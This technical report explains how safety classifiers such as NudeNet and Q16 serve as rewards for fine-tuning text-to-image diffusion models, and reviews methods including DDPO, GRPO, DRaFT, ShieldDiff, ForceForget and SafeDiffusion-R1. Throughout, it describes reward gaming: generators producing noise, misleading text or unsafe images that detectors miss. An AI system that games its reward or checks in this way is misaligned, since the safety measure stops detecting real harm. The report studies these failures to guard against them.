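# Making image-safety rewards harder to game during diffusion fine-tuning

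## How does a safety classifier become a training reward, and what does gaming it mean?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models, trained on very large collections of captioned images from the web. Those collections include nudity, gore and hateful imagery, so the generators can produce them too, sometimes when the prompt doesn't ask for them. One way to reduce this is fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training that adjusts a finished model towards a new goal. In fine-tuning by reward, that goal is to increase a number called the reward. The reward can come from a safety classifier, a separate network that scores how likely an image is to be unsafe, with lower scores giving higher rewards.

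The classifier, or detector, then scores the generated images automatically, and developers compute the safety reward from those scores. Because detectors make mistakes, training can raise the reward either by making the images safer or by producing images that the detector misjudges. Researchers call the second outcome reward gaming, reward hacking or overoptimization. The four main countermeasures are combining several detectors, penalising the generator for drifting away from a saved copy of itself, retraining the detector on the unsafe images it misses, and building a detector that is harder to fool from the start. How well any of these can work depends on how the detector's score for a finished image is used to update the generator's weights.

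### From noise to image, step by step

*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion models are trained. A fixed process adds a little random noise to a clean image $x_0$ at each of $T$ steps, until the result $x_T$ is close to pure noise. A network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the generator starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, guided by the prompt $c$, to remove some of the noise on each pass. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, does this on a compressed version of the image and then converts the result to pixels.

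At each denoising step, the network predicts the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws a random image near that prediction. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses this randomness to treat image generation as a series of decisions that reinforcement learning can handle. The situation at each step is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next image, $x_{t-1}$. The policy, or the rule that picks actions, is the generator itself. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished picture earns a score $r(x_0, c)$. Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps, so all 50 decisions share a single score.

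Reinforcement learning needs to know how probable an action was, but nobody can compute exactly how probable a finished image was under a diffusion model. Treating each denoising step as an action solves this problem, because each step is a draw from a simple bell-shaped distribution and its probability is easy to calculate. But as Lamba and colleagues point out, a score that arrives only at the end doesn't show whether a fault arose early or late in the denoising.

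### Three routes from the verdict to the generator

Policy gradients treat the detector as a sealed box: an image goes in and a score comes out. In the method of Black and colleagues, called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), the generator makes a batch of 256 images, the reward function scores them, and the update makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. In its simplest form the update follows

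$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $J$ for the average reward. The logarithmic term is the direction in which to move the weights so that a given step becomes more probable, and the reward multiplies it. The reward enters only as a number. Nothing in the formula depends on how the score would change if a pixel changed, so the score can come from any program whatever, including one with no derivative. In practice Black and colleagues also keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt and normalise by them, which stops easy prompts from dominating.

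GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gets its baseline from a direct comparison. The generator makes a group of images from the same prompt, and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes images that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If the safety reward is pass-or-fail and every image in a group passes, the generator learns nothing from that group because every score equals the average.

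*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to flow models. A flow model ordinarily follows a deterministic path from noise to image, which leaves no alternatives for a training method that learns by trying different actions. *Flow-GRPO* therefore replaces the path with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every step. It also cuts the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster on the paper's non-safety tasks without lowering the final reward. With a safety reward, this would mean that the detector scores rough ten-step images throughout training, rather than the forty-step images users receive.

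Backpropagation opens the box. If the detector is a neural network, one can compute how its score would respond to a small change in every pixel, and carry that information back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their version DRaFT. By the chain rule of calculus the update has two factors,

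$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

and the first of them is the detector's own gradient: a map of which changes to the picture would raise the reward fastest. To save memory, Clark and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). They also found that it pays to carry the gradient back through only the last few denoising steps, or even the last one. The gain in speed is large. On a reward for aesthetic quality, DRaFT raised scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

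Two of Clark and colleagues' demonstrations come close to the safety case, though neither used a safety detector. In one, the reward penalised an object detector's scores for people, and the areas of the boxes it drew around them, on the prompt "a farmer market". Before fine-tuning, most of the images had people in the background; afterwards, they showed only vegetables. In the other, the researchers set out to produce errors. They prompted for one animal, such as a mouse, and rewarded the generator when a standard image classifier labelled the result a cat. The fine-tuned generator changed surface features that the classifier relies on, putting cat-like textures on animals whose shapes stayed mostly the same. This shows that a fine-tuned generator can produce such errors, but because the experiment was designed to cause them, it is limited evidence of how often they arise when nobody is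 seeking them.

Backpropagating through a reward requires it to be differentiable. For a reward that isn't, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes training a differentiable model to imitate it. This takes extra data and modelling work even when the original reward is accurate. It also adds another possible source of error, because the generator is then optimised against the imitation.

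Preference training dispenses with the score and works from pairs. For a given prompt, the training set holds a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$. A detector can produce such labels cheaply: the generator makes two images, the detector scores both, and the one that looks safer to the detector becomes the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pairs with the loss

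$$-\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(L^+ - L^+_{\text{ref}}) - (L^- - L^-_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $L^+$ is the generator's error when it denoises the preferred image, $L^+_{\text{ref}}$ is the error of a frozen reference model on the same image, and $L^-$ and $L^-_{\text{ref}}$ are the same errors for the rejected image. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls when the generator gets better than the reference at denoising the preferred image and worse at denoising the rejected one. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss for safety, but its labels come from matched safe and unsafe prompts rather than a detector. When a detector assigns the labels, its errors produce wrong labels. If both images in a pair are unsafe and the detector catches only one, the generator learns to prefer the one the detector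 missed.

Of these routes, only backpropagation exposes the detector's gradients to the generator. Policy gradients expose its scores on new images in every round. Preference pairs expose the least if the developer labels them only once, because the generator then gets no further feedback from the detector. Labeling new images each round restores that feedback.

### NudeNet and Q16

notai.tech's *NudeNet* is a software package that finds body parts. For each image it returns a list of detections, each with a class name, a confidence score and a box that marks the place. The package has 18 classes, which notai.tech lists in full: exposed buttocks, covered and exposed female breasts, bellies, feet, armpits, male and female faces and so on. Because the output is a list, a developer who wants a reward must add a rule that turns it into one number, and must decide which classes count as unsafe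 and at what confidence.

All 18 NudeNet classes describe bodies. None covers blood, weapons, hate symbols or self-harm, so a reward built on NudeNet alone would give the maximum score to an image of a massacre if everyone in it were clothed. The classes also don't describe the scene around the body, so a developer can't use them to distinguish an anatomy lesson from pornography.

Q16 detects a much wider range of content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced it to help people document image collections. It is named after a question in a standard documentation form, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. Q16 uses CLIP, a model trained on more than 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and text similar embeddings, which are lists of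 numbers. Q16 stores learned prompts for inappropriate content and for its opposite as embeddings, and classifies an image by which of these is closer to the image's own embedding.

The prompts came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people rated 2,941 images on a moral scale. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and used the 712 with a mean above 3.5 as counterexamples. On images held back from tuning, the best version of Q16 was 96.3% accurate and found about 97% of the inappropriate images. Conventional image classifiers trained on ImageNet were 78% to 85% accurate. Q16's results are good, but they cover only clear cases, because the 1,267 images with middling ratings were left out of both classes. A generator trained with Q16 as a reward may well drift towards the unclear cases.

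Q16's blind spots are harder to list than NudeNet's because its concept of inappropriate content is encoded in learned numbers rather than a list of labels. Schramowski and colleagues warn that this concept may mostly reflect the people who chose and rated the images, along with CLIP's web training data. Their working definition covers abusive, indecent, obscene and menacing material, but not breaches of law, privacy or copyright. Q16 marked about 40,000 ImageNet images as potentially inappropriate, a deliberately broad selection that the researchers meant human reviewers to check. A training loop has no such reviewer, so every false alarm pushes the generator away from a harmless image.

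Any detector has difficulty with context. *AlignGuard* (Liu and colleagues) gives the example of knives, which are harmless in a picture of a kitchen but part of the harm in a scene of harassment. Q16 may be able to tell these cases apart because it scores the whole picture, while a detector that only checks for a list of body parts cannot. Researchers often use both detectors to measure safety. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as unsafe if either one flags it, though it uses them only for evaluation, not for training.

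### What counts as gaming

Most definitions of reward gaming come from work on aesthetics and prompt-following. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be lower in quality or to show undesirable patterns. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues define it as reward rising at the cost of image quality or diversity. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for human preference and prompt consistency, and found that a range of reward models gave high scores to images with visible artifacts.

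These definitions miss one way a safety reward can fail. An image may be sharp, attractive and faithful to the prompt but still unsafe, and quality measures would not detect the problem. It helps to distinguish the different reasons an image might pass the safety classifier.

An *existing miss* is an unsafe image that the generator produced before fine-tuning and the detector passed. Training doesn't have to discover such images. It can leave them alone while removing the unsafe images the detector catches, or it can make them more common. A developer can look for existing misses before training by having people check a sample of the images that pass.

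An *induced miss* is a kind of unsafe image that the original generator hardly ever produced and that training has shaped to pass the classifier. The nearest analogue in the work of Clark and colleagues is the mouse with the texture of a cat, which a person still recognizes as a mouse but the classifier no longer labels as one. Checking the original generator's output won't reveal induced misses, because training has not yet produced them.

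A *degenerate image* passes the detector because it is noise, is empty, or has nothing to do with the prompt. It is harmless, but the generator is no longer useful for that prompt. Deciding which images count as degenerate takes some judgement, because a safe generator should depart somewhat from an unsafe prompt. *AlignGuard* aims for a safe image with content and structure similar to the unsafe one. By that standard, a quiet street is a good response to a prompt for a street fight and a grey rectangle is a bad one, although a detector would pass both.

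Black and colleagues documented two cases of gaming, neither of which involved a safety reward. In the first, the reward was the image's file size after JPEG compression, so the generator was trained to make images that compress badly. At first it added sharp edges and fine detail to pictures of animals. Eventually the animals disappeared, and it produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. The reward still measured what it was supposed to measure, since noise does compress badly, but the unstated assumption that the output would remain a picture of an animal was wrong. The same assumption is easy to make when the reward comes from a safety detector, which noise could satisfy because it contains no nudity.

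In the other case, the judge made a real mistake. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, wrote a short description of each picture, and the reward measured how closely that description matched the prompt. Image generators have trouble counting, and this one learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which led LLaVA to report six. This has the form of an induced miss if the original generator seldom wrote such text into its pictures, which is a reasonable assumption, though Black and colleagues give no figure.

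Policy-gradient training produced both cases without access to the judge's gradients. Keeping a detector's gradients secret may slow gaming, because backpropagation raises a reward much faster, but it does not prevent it. Black and colleagues wrote that no general-purpose method for preventing gaming existed at the time, and they checked the saved versions of each model by hand and kept the last one from before the model began to deteriorate.

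They also give a small example of how to catch gaming with a second score that isn't used in training. They fine-tuned a generator on four prompts, using a learned model of human preference as the reward, and tracked a separate aesthetic score. For one of the prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. A held-out detector serves the same purpose for safety. Its usefulness depends on how independent it is of the detector used as the reward, because a second detector with the same blind spots would misjudge the same images.

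### One hundred images

In an invented example, the original generator makes 100 images from one unsafe prompt. The detector flags 60, all of them unsafe, and passes 40, of which 35 are safe and 5 are unsafe. (Real detectors also flag some safe images, but this example leaves those out.) The detector's miss rate, the share of unsafe images that it passes, is 5 out of 65, or 7.7%.

If fine-tuning succeeds completely by the detector's measure, the generator never again makes an image that the detector flags. If the images that pass keep their original proportions, 12.5% of the new output is unsafe, the same share as among the 40 images that passed before fine-tuning (5 of 40).

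| Per 100 images | Original generator | After perfect compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe and flagged | 60 | 0 |
| Unsafe and missed | 5 | 12.5 |
| Safe and passed | 35 | 87.5 |
| Unsafe according to the detector | 60% | 0% |
| Actually unsafe | 65% | 12.5% |

The drop from 65% to 12.5% is a real improvement, and it involves no gaming, because the remaining unsafe images are all of kinds the detector already missed. But using the same detector to filter the original generator's output would have given users the same mixture of safe and unsafe images. The advantage of training is that it puts the protection in the weights, where someone who downloads the model can't simply switch it off. It doesn't make the detector more accurate. The number of unsafe images the detector misses even rises from 5 to 12.5 per hundred generated, because the generator now replaces the images the detector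 would have caught with more of the kinds that pass, some of which are unsafe.

The reward also does nothing to keep the share of misses among passing images at 12.5%. If the 100 images formed a single GRPO group, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the mean would be 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Each flagged image would get an advantage of about −0.82 and each passing image about +1.22, so the five misses would get the same advantage as the 35 safe images. A generator that made only safe images would get a perfect reward, and so would one that made only misses, existing or induced, or only grey rectangles. The detector would count 0% of images as unsafe in all these cases, so a developer would need human reviewers, or a held-out detector that errs on different images, to tell them apart.

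## How do current safety-training methods build their rewards, and is there evidence of gaming?

Five methods published between 2024 and 2026 show the main ways of training a text-to-image generator for safety. Two of them add a detector's score to a measure of what the picture shows. The third uses no detector and compares each image with a piece of text. The fourth leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small controller to steer it, and the fifth learns from pairs of images prepared in advance. All five start from versions of Stable Diffusion and use prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. The papers all report far fewer unsafe images after training. How much of that drop is real depends on what was rewarded during training and which detector was used to count the unsafe images.

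### Detector scores with an alignment term

*ShieldDiff* (2024), a preprint without peer review, has the simplest reward. The first part uses NudeNet and weights each class of exposed body part by how much nudity it reveals. The second is a CLIP score, which measures how closely the image matches the prompt. DDPO then adjusts a small set of LoRA weights to raise the total. The CLIP score is meant to limit unwanted changes to the generator, which lost some image quality and followed prompts less well when trained with the nudity reward alone.

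The evaluation also used NudeNet, with the same five classes counted as unsafe in training and testing. By that measure, 97.8% of the images generated from 931 sexual I2P prompts were clean. An image that closely matches an unsafe prompt tends to contain some unsafe content, so the two parts of the reward conflict on the prompts that matter most.

Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, avoid this conflict by leaving the prompt out of the reward. Their safety term uses two scores from a classifier of sexual images, one for "Neutral" and one for "Porn":

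$$r_{\text{safe}} = s_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,s_{\text{porn}}$$

They expected this term alone to lead to arbitrary images. The classifier recognises only a limited range of content, so it has no reason to prefer one harmless picture to another, or a sensible picture to a meaningless one. They therefore added an alignment term:

$$r_{\text{align}} = \text{CLIP}\big(x_0, \tau(\text{BLIP}(x_0))\big) + \text{CLIP}(x_0, c_\phi)$$

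BLIP is an image-captioning model, and $\tau$ is a filter that deletes sexual keywords. If the prompt "naked" produces an image that BLIP describes as "a nude woman with blond hair", the filter shortens the caption to "a woman with blond hair", and the image earns a reward for matching the shortened caption. The second part compares every image with one fixed phrase, "a photo of person wearing cloth", which keeps later training from drifting. Han and Li scale the safety and alignment terms to the same range and add them with equal weight.

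The caption part of the reward compares an image with a description of itself, so any image that BLIP can describe accurately scores well. This should keep out noise, but it does little to keep the image on the topic the user asked for. Training used only four one-word prompts ("nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic"), which specify little for an image to match. The objective has no KL penalty, and the other restraints on the generator are indirect: a limit on the size of each update, LoRA weights, and an added layer that changes only the last 4 of the 77 text tokens the generator receives.

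One experiment tested the prediction about arbitrary images by training with one reward at a time. With only the safety term, the share of images without detected nudity rose from 90.8% after 10 epochs to 96.1% after 50, while the CLIP score fell from 31.05 to 29.84. Apart from epoch 40, prompt-following declined slowly rather than collapsing. The CLIP score at that epoch was 21.16, far below the values on either side, which could be a typing error or a brief breakdown. With only the alignment term, the CLIP score held at about 31.0 and the share of images without detected nudity reached 93.9%.

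The two together gave a clean share of 98.0% after 60 epochs. Oddly, doubling the weight on the safety term cut it to 82.0%, so some of these differences probably reflect variation between runs.

For the main test, Han and Li switched to NudeNet, which they had not used in training. NudeNet's detections across I2P fell from 810 to 38. They used a fine-tuned Q16 to test a version trained to remove both violence and nudity. Q16 flagged between 9.5% and 14.3% of that version's images, depending on the category, compared with 32.5% to 36.5% for the original generator.

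### A reward without a safety classifier

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid training a safety classifier. It uses the embeddings of HPSv2, a CLIP-based model that predicts which images people will prefer. The method averages the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and separately averages those of three unsafe phrases, such as "pornographic material". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction $v$.

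When a prompt's own embedding $z_T$ points away from $v$, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts the text against which it scores the image:

$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Here $z_I$ is the image's embedding. The generator receives the original prompt, but the reward measures how well the image matches a safer version of it. For prompts that count as safe, the reward measures how well the image matches the original prompt. Training uses GRPO.

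Several things limit how much the generator changes. Training changes only about 2.4 million LoRA weights, under 0.3% of the total. The method permits only very small updates and adds a KL penalty. Most of the training prompts are also harmless, with about 7,100 asking for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, and 1,900 asking for nudity. The KL penalty may slow each step without limiting the total change. The main text describes it as a check on moving too far from the previous iteration. The appendix mentions a reference model, but its formula uses the ratio between the current generator and the one that made the latest batch.

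The paper's abstract reports 18.07% inappropriate content and 15 nudity detections together, but the figures come from different models. The 15 detections come from a variant called "Unsafe Anchor", which penalises unsafe content without using safe phrases as targets.

| I2P results | Original generator | Main model | "Unsafe Anchor" variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate, by Q16 | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
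| NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| of these, feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 27 | 12 |
| of these, breasts, genitals and buttocks | 304 | 4 | 3 |

The two trained models are nearly equal on the body parts that most people would call nudity, and almost all of the gap between 31 and 15 comes from feet, bellies and armpits. The variant with fewer nudity detections does much worse than the other on Q16, which covers a wider range of harms.

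The main model's score also rose from 42.08% to 47.83% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and place. Part of the gain comes from practice, since most of the model's training prompts were in the style of that test. A model trained only on the nudity prompts reached 44.12%.

Dropping the classifier doesn't remove the possibility of gaming, because the reward is still one network's reading of an image. For any given prompt the denominator in the formula is a constant, and GRPO's comparison within a group cancels it out. The ranking of images from an unsafe prompt therefore depends on

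$$z_I \cdot z_T + 0.5\, z_I \cdot v$$

The first term still rewards matching the unsafe prompt, and it has twice the weight of the second. An image can score highest by being safer, or by keeping much of what the prompt describes while something else, such as its style or setting, moves its embedding towards the safe phrases. Kumar and colleagues found that explicit images scored below 0.08 under the steered reward, while images for harmless prompts typically scored 0.25 to 0.30, so the steering worked against plainly explicit images. This is weaker evidence that it works against borderline ones. The method also relies on the text embedding to identify unsafe prompts. If it misses one, the reward favours images that show exactly what the prompt describes.

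The choice of phrases also matters. A variant with a longer, more varied list written by ChatGPT scored only 10.8 on GenEval, which the paper describes as a collapse in usefulness.

### Keeping the detector's score out of the generator's weights

The methods so far use the reward to change the generator itself. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) instead freezes the generator and trains a separate network of about 0.8 million weights to intervene while the image forms. At nine points in a 50-step run, this controller receives a summary of the half-finished image and an estimate of how unsafe the result will be, then outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of a correction. To find the correction's direction, the method compares what the generator would do for the user's prompt and for an explicitly unsafe one, and subtracts part of what the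 two share.

Each intervention earns its own reward:

$$r_t = \lambda_t\,(\hat s_{\text{before}} - \hat s_{\text{after}}) - \text{cost of intervening} - \text{distance from the unmodified path}$$

The last two terms keep the output close to what the frozen generator would have made. The finished image then gets a final reward for its aesthetic score and its match with the prompt, minus its unsafe score. Because the controller receives step rewards throughout denoising, it can learn which corrections helped.

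The unsafe score for a finished image is 40% NudeNet and 60% OpenAI's moderation service. Querying both at every intervention would be slow, so Han and Lee trained a small probe to imitate them, using 5,000 runs of the unmodified generator. The probe supplies $\hat s$ for the step rewards, and the two real detectors score only the finished image. An image counts as unsafe above 0.5, so NudeNet can't flag one by itself, because it adds at most 0.4 to the total. The appendix lists the moderation endpoint as "text-moderation-latest", which suggests a text model, and doesn't explain how it scored images.

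Removing the step rewards raised the share of unsafe images on ordinary I2P prompts from 0.19 to 0.31. Removing the final reward raised it only to 0.22, but worsened both image quality and prompt-following. Small differences mean little here, because the complete method's share of unsafe images is 0.19 in this comparison and 0.21 in the main results.

The controller chooses only one number at each point, so it is far less able than a fine-tuned generator to produce new kinds of image. That should make induced misses rarer, though the controller could still learn to correct just enough to pass the detectors.

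In *AlignGuard*, Liu and colleagues use no detector scores in training. A language model writes an unsafe prompt about one of 723 harmful concepts, then rewrites it without the harmful element. The generator makes an image from each prompt, and the image from the rewritten prompt is treated as the preferred one. Training applies the DPO loss to each pair twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe one. This teaches the generator to depart from unsafe requests while still following harmless ones. The frozen reference model in the loss keeps the generator close to its original behavior.

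Training therefore can't teach the model a detector's mistakes, but some labels are still wrong because an unsafe prompt doesn't always produce an unsafe image. Q16 and NudeNet, the detectors used to evaluate the results, flagged only 43% of the images from the dataset's unsafe prompts, so many "rejected" images may have been harmless.

After training, the detectors flagged 7% of images from prompts held back from the dataset, down from 51%, and 11% of images from I2P prompts, down from 36%. (The paper's text gives 8% for I2P, but its table gives 11% for this model.) Liu and colleagues also tried using a plain black image as the preferred response to every unsafe prompt. The detectors then flagged 21% of the output, so training towards a black image gave a worse safety score as well as worse pictures.

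### Direct evidence of gaming

The clearest case of gaming comes from a deliberately crude reward that Kumar and colleagues tried for comparison. It used only unsafe prompts and rewarded the generator for images that did not match them, without specifying what the images should show instead. The generator learned to produce structureless pictures that matched no text, safe or unsafe. NudeNet's average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, better than with every other reward in the comparison except the steered one, which reached 0.002. The failure was visible in the quality measures. FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a reference set, rose from 90.91 to 167.49, and the score for matching prompts fell from 27.07 to 23.31.

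Here the model games a safety reward by producing degenerate images. Milder forms of this appear elsewhere. *ShieldDiff* lost quality without its CLIP term, and Han and Li saw prompt-following slowly decline when they used their safety term alone. In each case, the developers noticed and added an incentive for recognisable images to the reward.

Such additions do nothing against induced misses. None of these experiments documents an induced miss, but none was a good test for one. The safety figures in *ForceForget*, *SafeDiffusion-R1* and Han and Lee's paper all come from automatic detectors. The papers print selected examples but report no systematic check by people.

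Han and Lee came closest to measuring gaming directly. They trained their probe on runs of the unmodified generator, then tested whether it stayed accurate once the controller was changing the images to lower the probe's score. The share of unsafe cases it missed rose from 4% to 6%. This is consistent with mild gaming, but a probe may also lose some accuracy on any images unlike its training data. Because the test relied on NudeNet and the moderation service to label images as unsafe, it would not count an unsafe image as a miss if the image fooled both of them as well as the probe.

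They also attacked the probe by altering half-finished images to raise the final unsafe score while keeping the probe's estimate low. Its miss rate rose to 13%, and to 17% when the attack accounted for the whole control loop. The probe therefore has exploitable weaknesses, but ordinary training of this small controller exploited them only a little, if at all. A generator with millions of trainable weights has more freedom to exploit such weaknesses, and nobody has published the same measurement for the fine-tuned generators in *ShieldDiff*, *ForceForget* or *SafeDiffusion-R1*.

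### How much a low detection count shows

Suppose a share $u$ of the images is really unsafe, and the judging detector has miss rate $m$. Leaving false alarms aside, it flags a share

$$p = u(1-m)$$

If a safety detector flags 2% of images and misses one unsafe image in ten, about 2.2% of the images are unsafe. If training has raised the miss rate to 80%, the same 2% means that 10% are unsafe. The flagged share and a miss rate measured before training aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

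How likely training is to have raised $m$ depends on how closely the judge resembles whatever supplied the reward.

| Method | Source of the safety signal | Judge | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ShieldDiff* | NudeNet | NudeNet | Same detector, same classes |
| Han and Lee | NudeNet, OpenAI moderation and a probe imitating them | The same two detectors, then Q16 | Complete in the main test, partial with Q16 |
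| Kumar and colleagues | HPSv2, based on CLIP | NudeNet and Q16 | Q16 also uses CLIP |
| Han and Li | A separate classifier of sexual images | NudeNet, and Q16 for wider harms | Different detectors, similar target |
| Liu and colleagues | Paired prompts | Q16 and NudeNet | No detector in training |

The 97.8% in *ShieldDiff* mostly shows that training achieved what it was rewarded for, so it is weak evidence about nudity that NudeNet misses. The fall from 810 detections to 38 in *ForceForget* is stronger evidence, because the generator never received NudeNet's scores. But Han and Li didn't measure how often the two detectors miss the same pictures.

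Han and Lee's check with Q16 is the best evidence against serious gaming. If their controller had mainly learned to make unsafe images that its training detectors miss, an outside detector should have flagged many more of its images than they did. On ordinary prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Q16 flagged 20% of the controller's images and the training detectors flagged 21%. For SAFREE, a competing method that can't have gamed the detectors because it involves no training, Q16 flagged 23% and the training detectors flagged 21%. The check isn't fully independent, since Q16 uses CLIP and the controller's final reward includes a CLIP score. It also wouldn't reveal unsafe images that all three detectors miss.

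Detector counts are imprecise even without gaming. Kumar and colleagues got 646 NudeNet detections and Han and Li got 810, although both used the same threshold and tested images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, without safety training, on the full I2P set. A difference of a dozen detections between methods in separate papers therefore means very little. False alarms also make low percentages hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that Q16 and NudeNet flagged 6% of images generated from harmless everyday captions, so the 7% that remained after their training could be almost entirely false alarms, and the figure would not reveal a few percent of unsafe images that the detectors missed.

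A small human review of the images that pass would fill most of this gap. If people examined 300 randomly chosen passing images from the trained generator and found none unsafe, the true share of unsafe images among those that pass would probably be below about 1%. Repeating the review on the original generator would show whether training had made misses more common.

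## Does combining several detectors close the gaps?

If a generator learns to exploit one detector's mistakes, a second detector with different weaknesses may still catch the unsafe images that the first one misses. An ensemble therefore has several detectors score each image and combines their scores into one reward with a fixed rule. How much protection this gives depends on how often the detectors miss the same images, which researchers have rarely measured for safety detectors. Good comparisons of individual safety detectors exist, but the experiments that trained models with ensembles used other rewards. Two trained language models, one rewarded image quality and prompt-following, and one rewarded a generator for leaving out teddy bears.

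### Rules for combining scores

Suppose $k$ detectors give an image the safety scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$, each between 0 and 1, where 1 means safe. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three combination rules for text rewards, and the same rules work for detectors:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \bar s, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i s_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar s - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2$$

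Here $\bar s$ is the average score, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much the reward falls when the detectors disagree.

If three detectors give an image safety scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the mean is 0.65, so the image still earns a fairly good reward even though the third detector rates it as almost certainly unsafe. The worst-case rule gives it 0.10. The variance of the three scores is about 0.15, so with a multiplier of 1 the variance-penalised reward is about 0.50.

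With the mean, the generator can offset a low score from one detector by raising the others. Han and Lee's controller used a weighted mean, so NudeNet alone could not make an image count as unsafe. Under the worst-case rule, a high reward requires a high score from every detector. The pass-or-fail version, the any-flag rule, rejects an image if any detector flags it.

The variance penalty falls between the two, but it is weak when scores run from 0 to 1, because the variance of three such scores can't exceed about 0.22. With a multiplier of 1, an image scored 1, 1 and 0 gets a reward of 0.44, while an image that all three detectors score at 0.40 gets 0.40. The image that one detector rates as certainly unsafe therefore gets the higher reward. A multiplier of 3 would reduce that image's reward to zero.

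Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, which give 0.90 and 0.26 respectively for the example image. The median is a poor choice for safety if only one detector can recognise a given kind of harm, because it ignores a single low score.

The worst-case rule needs scores on a common scale. A 0.7 from NudeNet, which scores individual body parts, doesn't mean the same as a 0.7 from Q16, which scores the whole picture. Even for a single detector, researchers choose different cut-offs. *SHIFT* (2026) counts NudeNet detections above 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower cut-offs. If one detector consistently gives lower safety scores than the rest, it will set the minimum for almost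 every image, and the ensemble will behave like that detector alone. Developers can avoid this by first calibrating each detector on human-labelled images.

### Adding a second detector to the 100-image example

In the earlier example, a detector passed 40 of 100 images, 35 safe and 5 unsafe, so 12.5% of the passing images were unsafe. We now add a second detector with the same 7.7% miss rate and reject any image that either one flags.

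If the two detectors err independently, the second one misses 7.7% of the 5 unsafe images that the first one missed, or about 0.4 of an image. The unsafe share of the passing images then falls to 0.4 out of 35.4, or about 1.1%. If the second detector instead misses half of the 5, 2.5 unsafe images remain and the share is 6.7%. If it misses all of them, the share stays at 12.5%. The second detector's own accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a developer who knows only how accurate each detector is can't tell which result to expect.

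All three figures also assume that training doesn't change the mix of images that pass. The combined reward does no more to ensure this than the reward from a single detector did.

The price of a second or third detector is more false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flag 5% of safe images, and do so independently, the any-flag rule rejects $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%, of the safe images. Requiring two flags out of three is much cheaper:

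| Three detectors, independent errors | Unsafe images passed | Safe images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Reject if at least two flag | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Reject if any flags | 0.05% | 14.3% |

On these numbers, a majority vote beats a single detector on both counts. But it only makes sense if all three detectors cover the same kind of harm. If only one covers violence, a majority vote will pass every violent image that neither of the others flags.

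The any-flag rule catches fewer unsafe images when the detectors' misses overlap, but it also rejects fewer safe images when their false alarms overlap. The best group of detectors would therefore miss different unsafe images and wrongly flag the same safe ones. Developers usually can't choose these properties separately, because a detector with a different design or different training data is likely to differ in both its misses and its false alarms.

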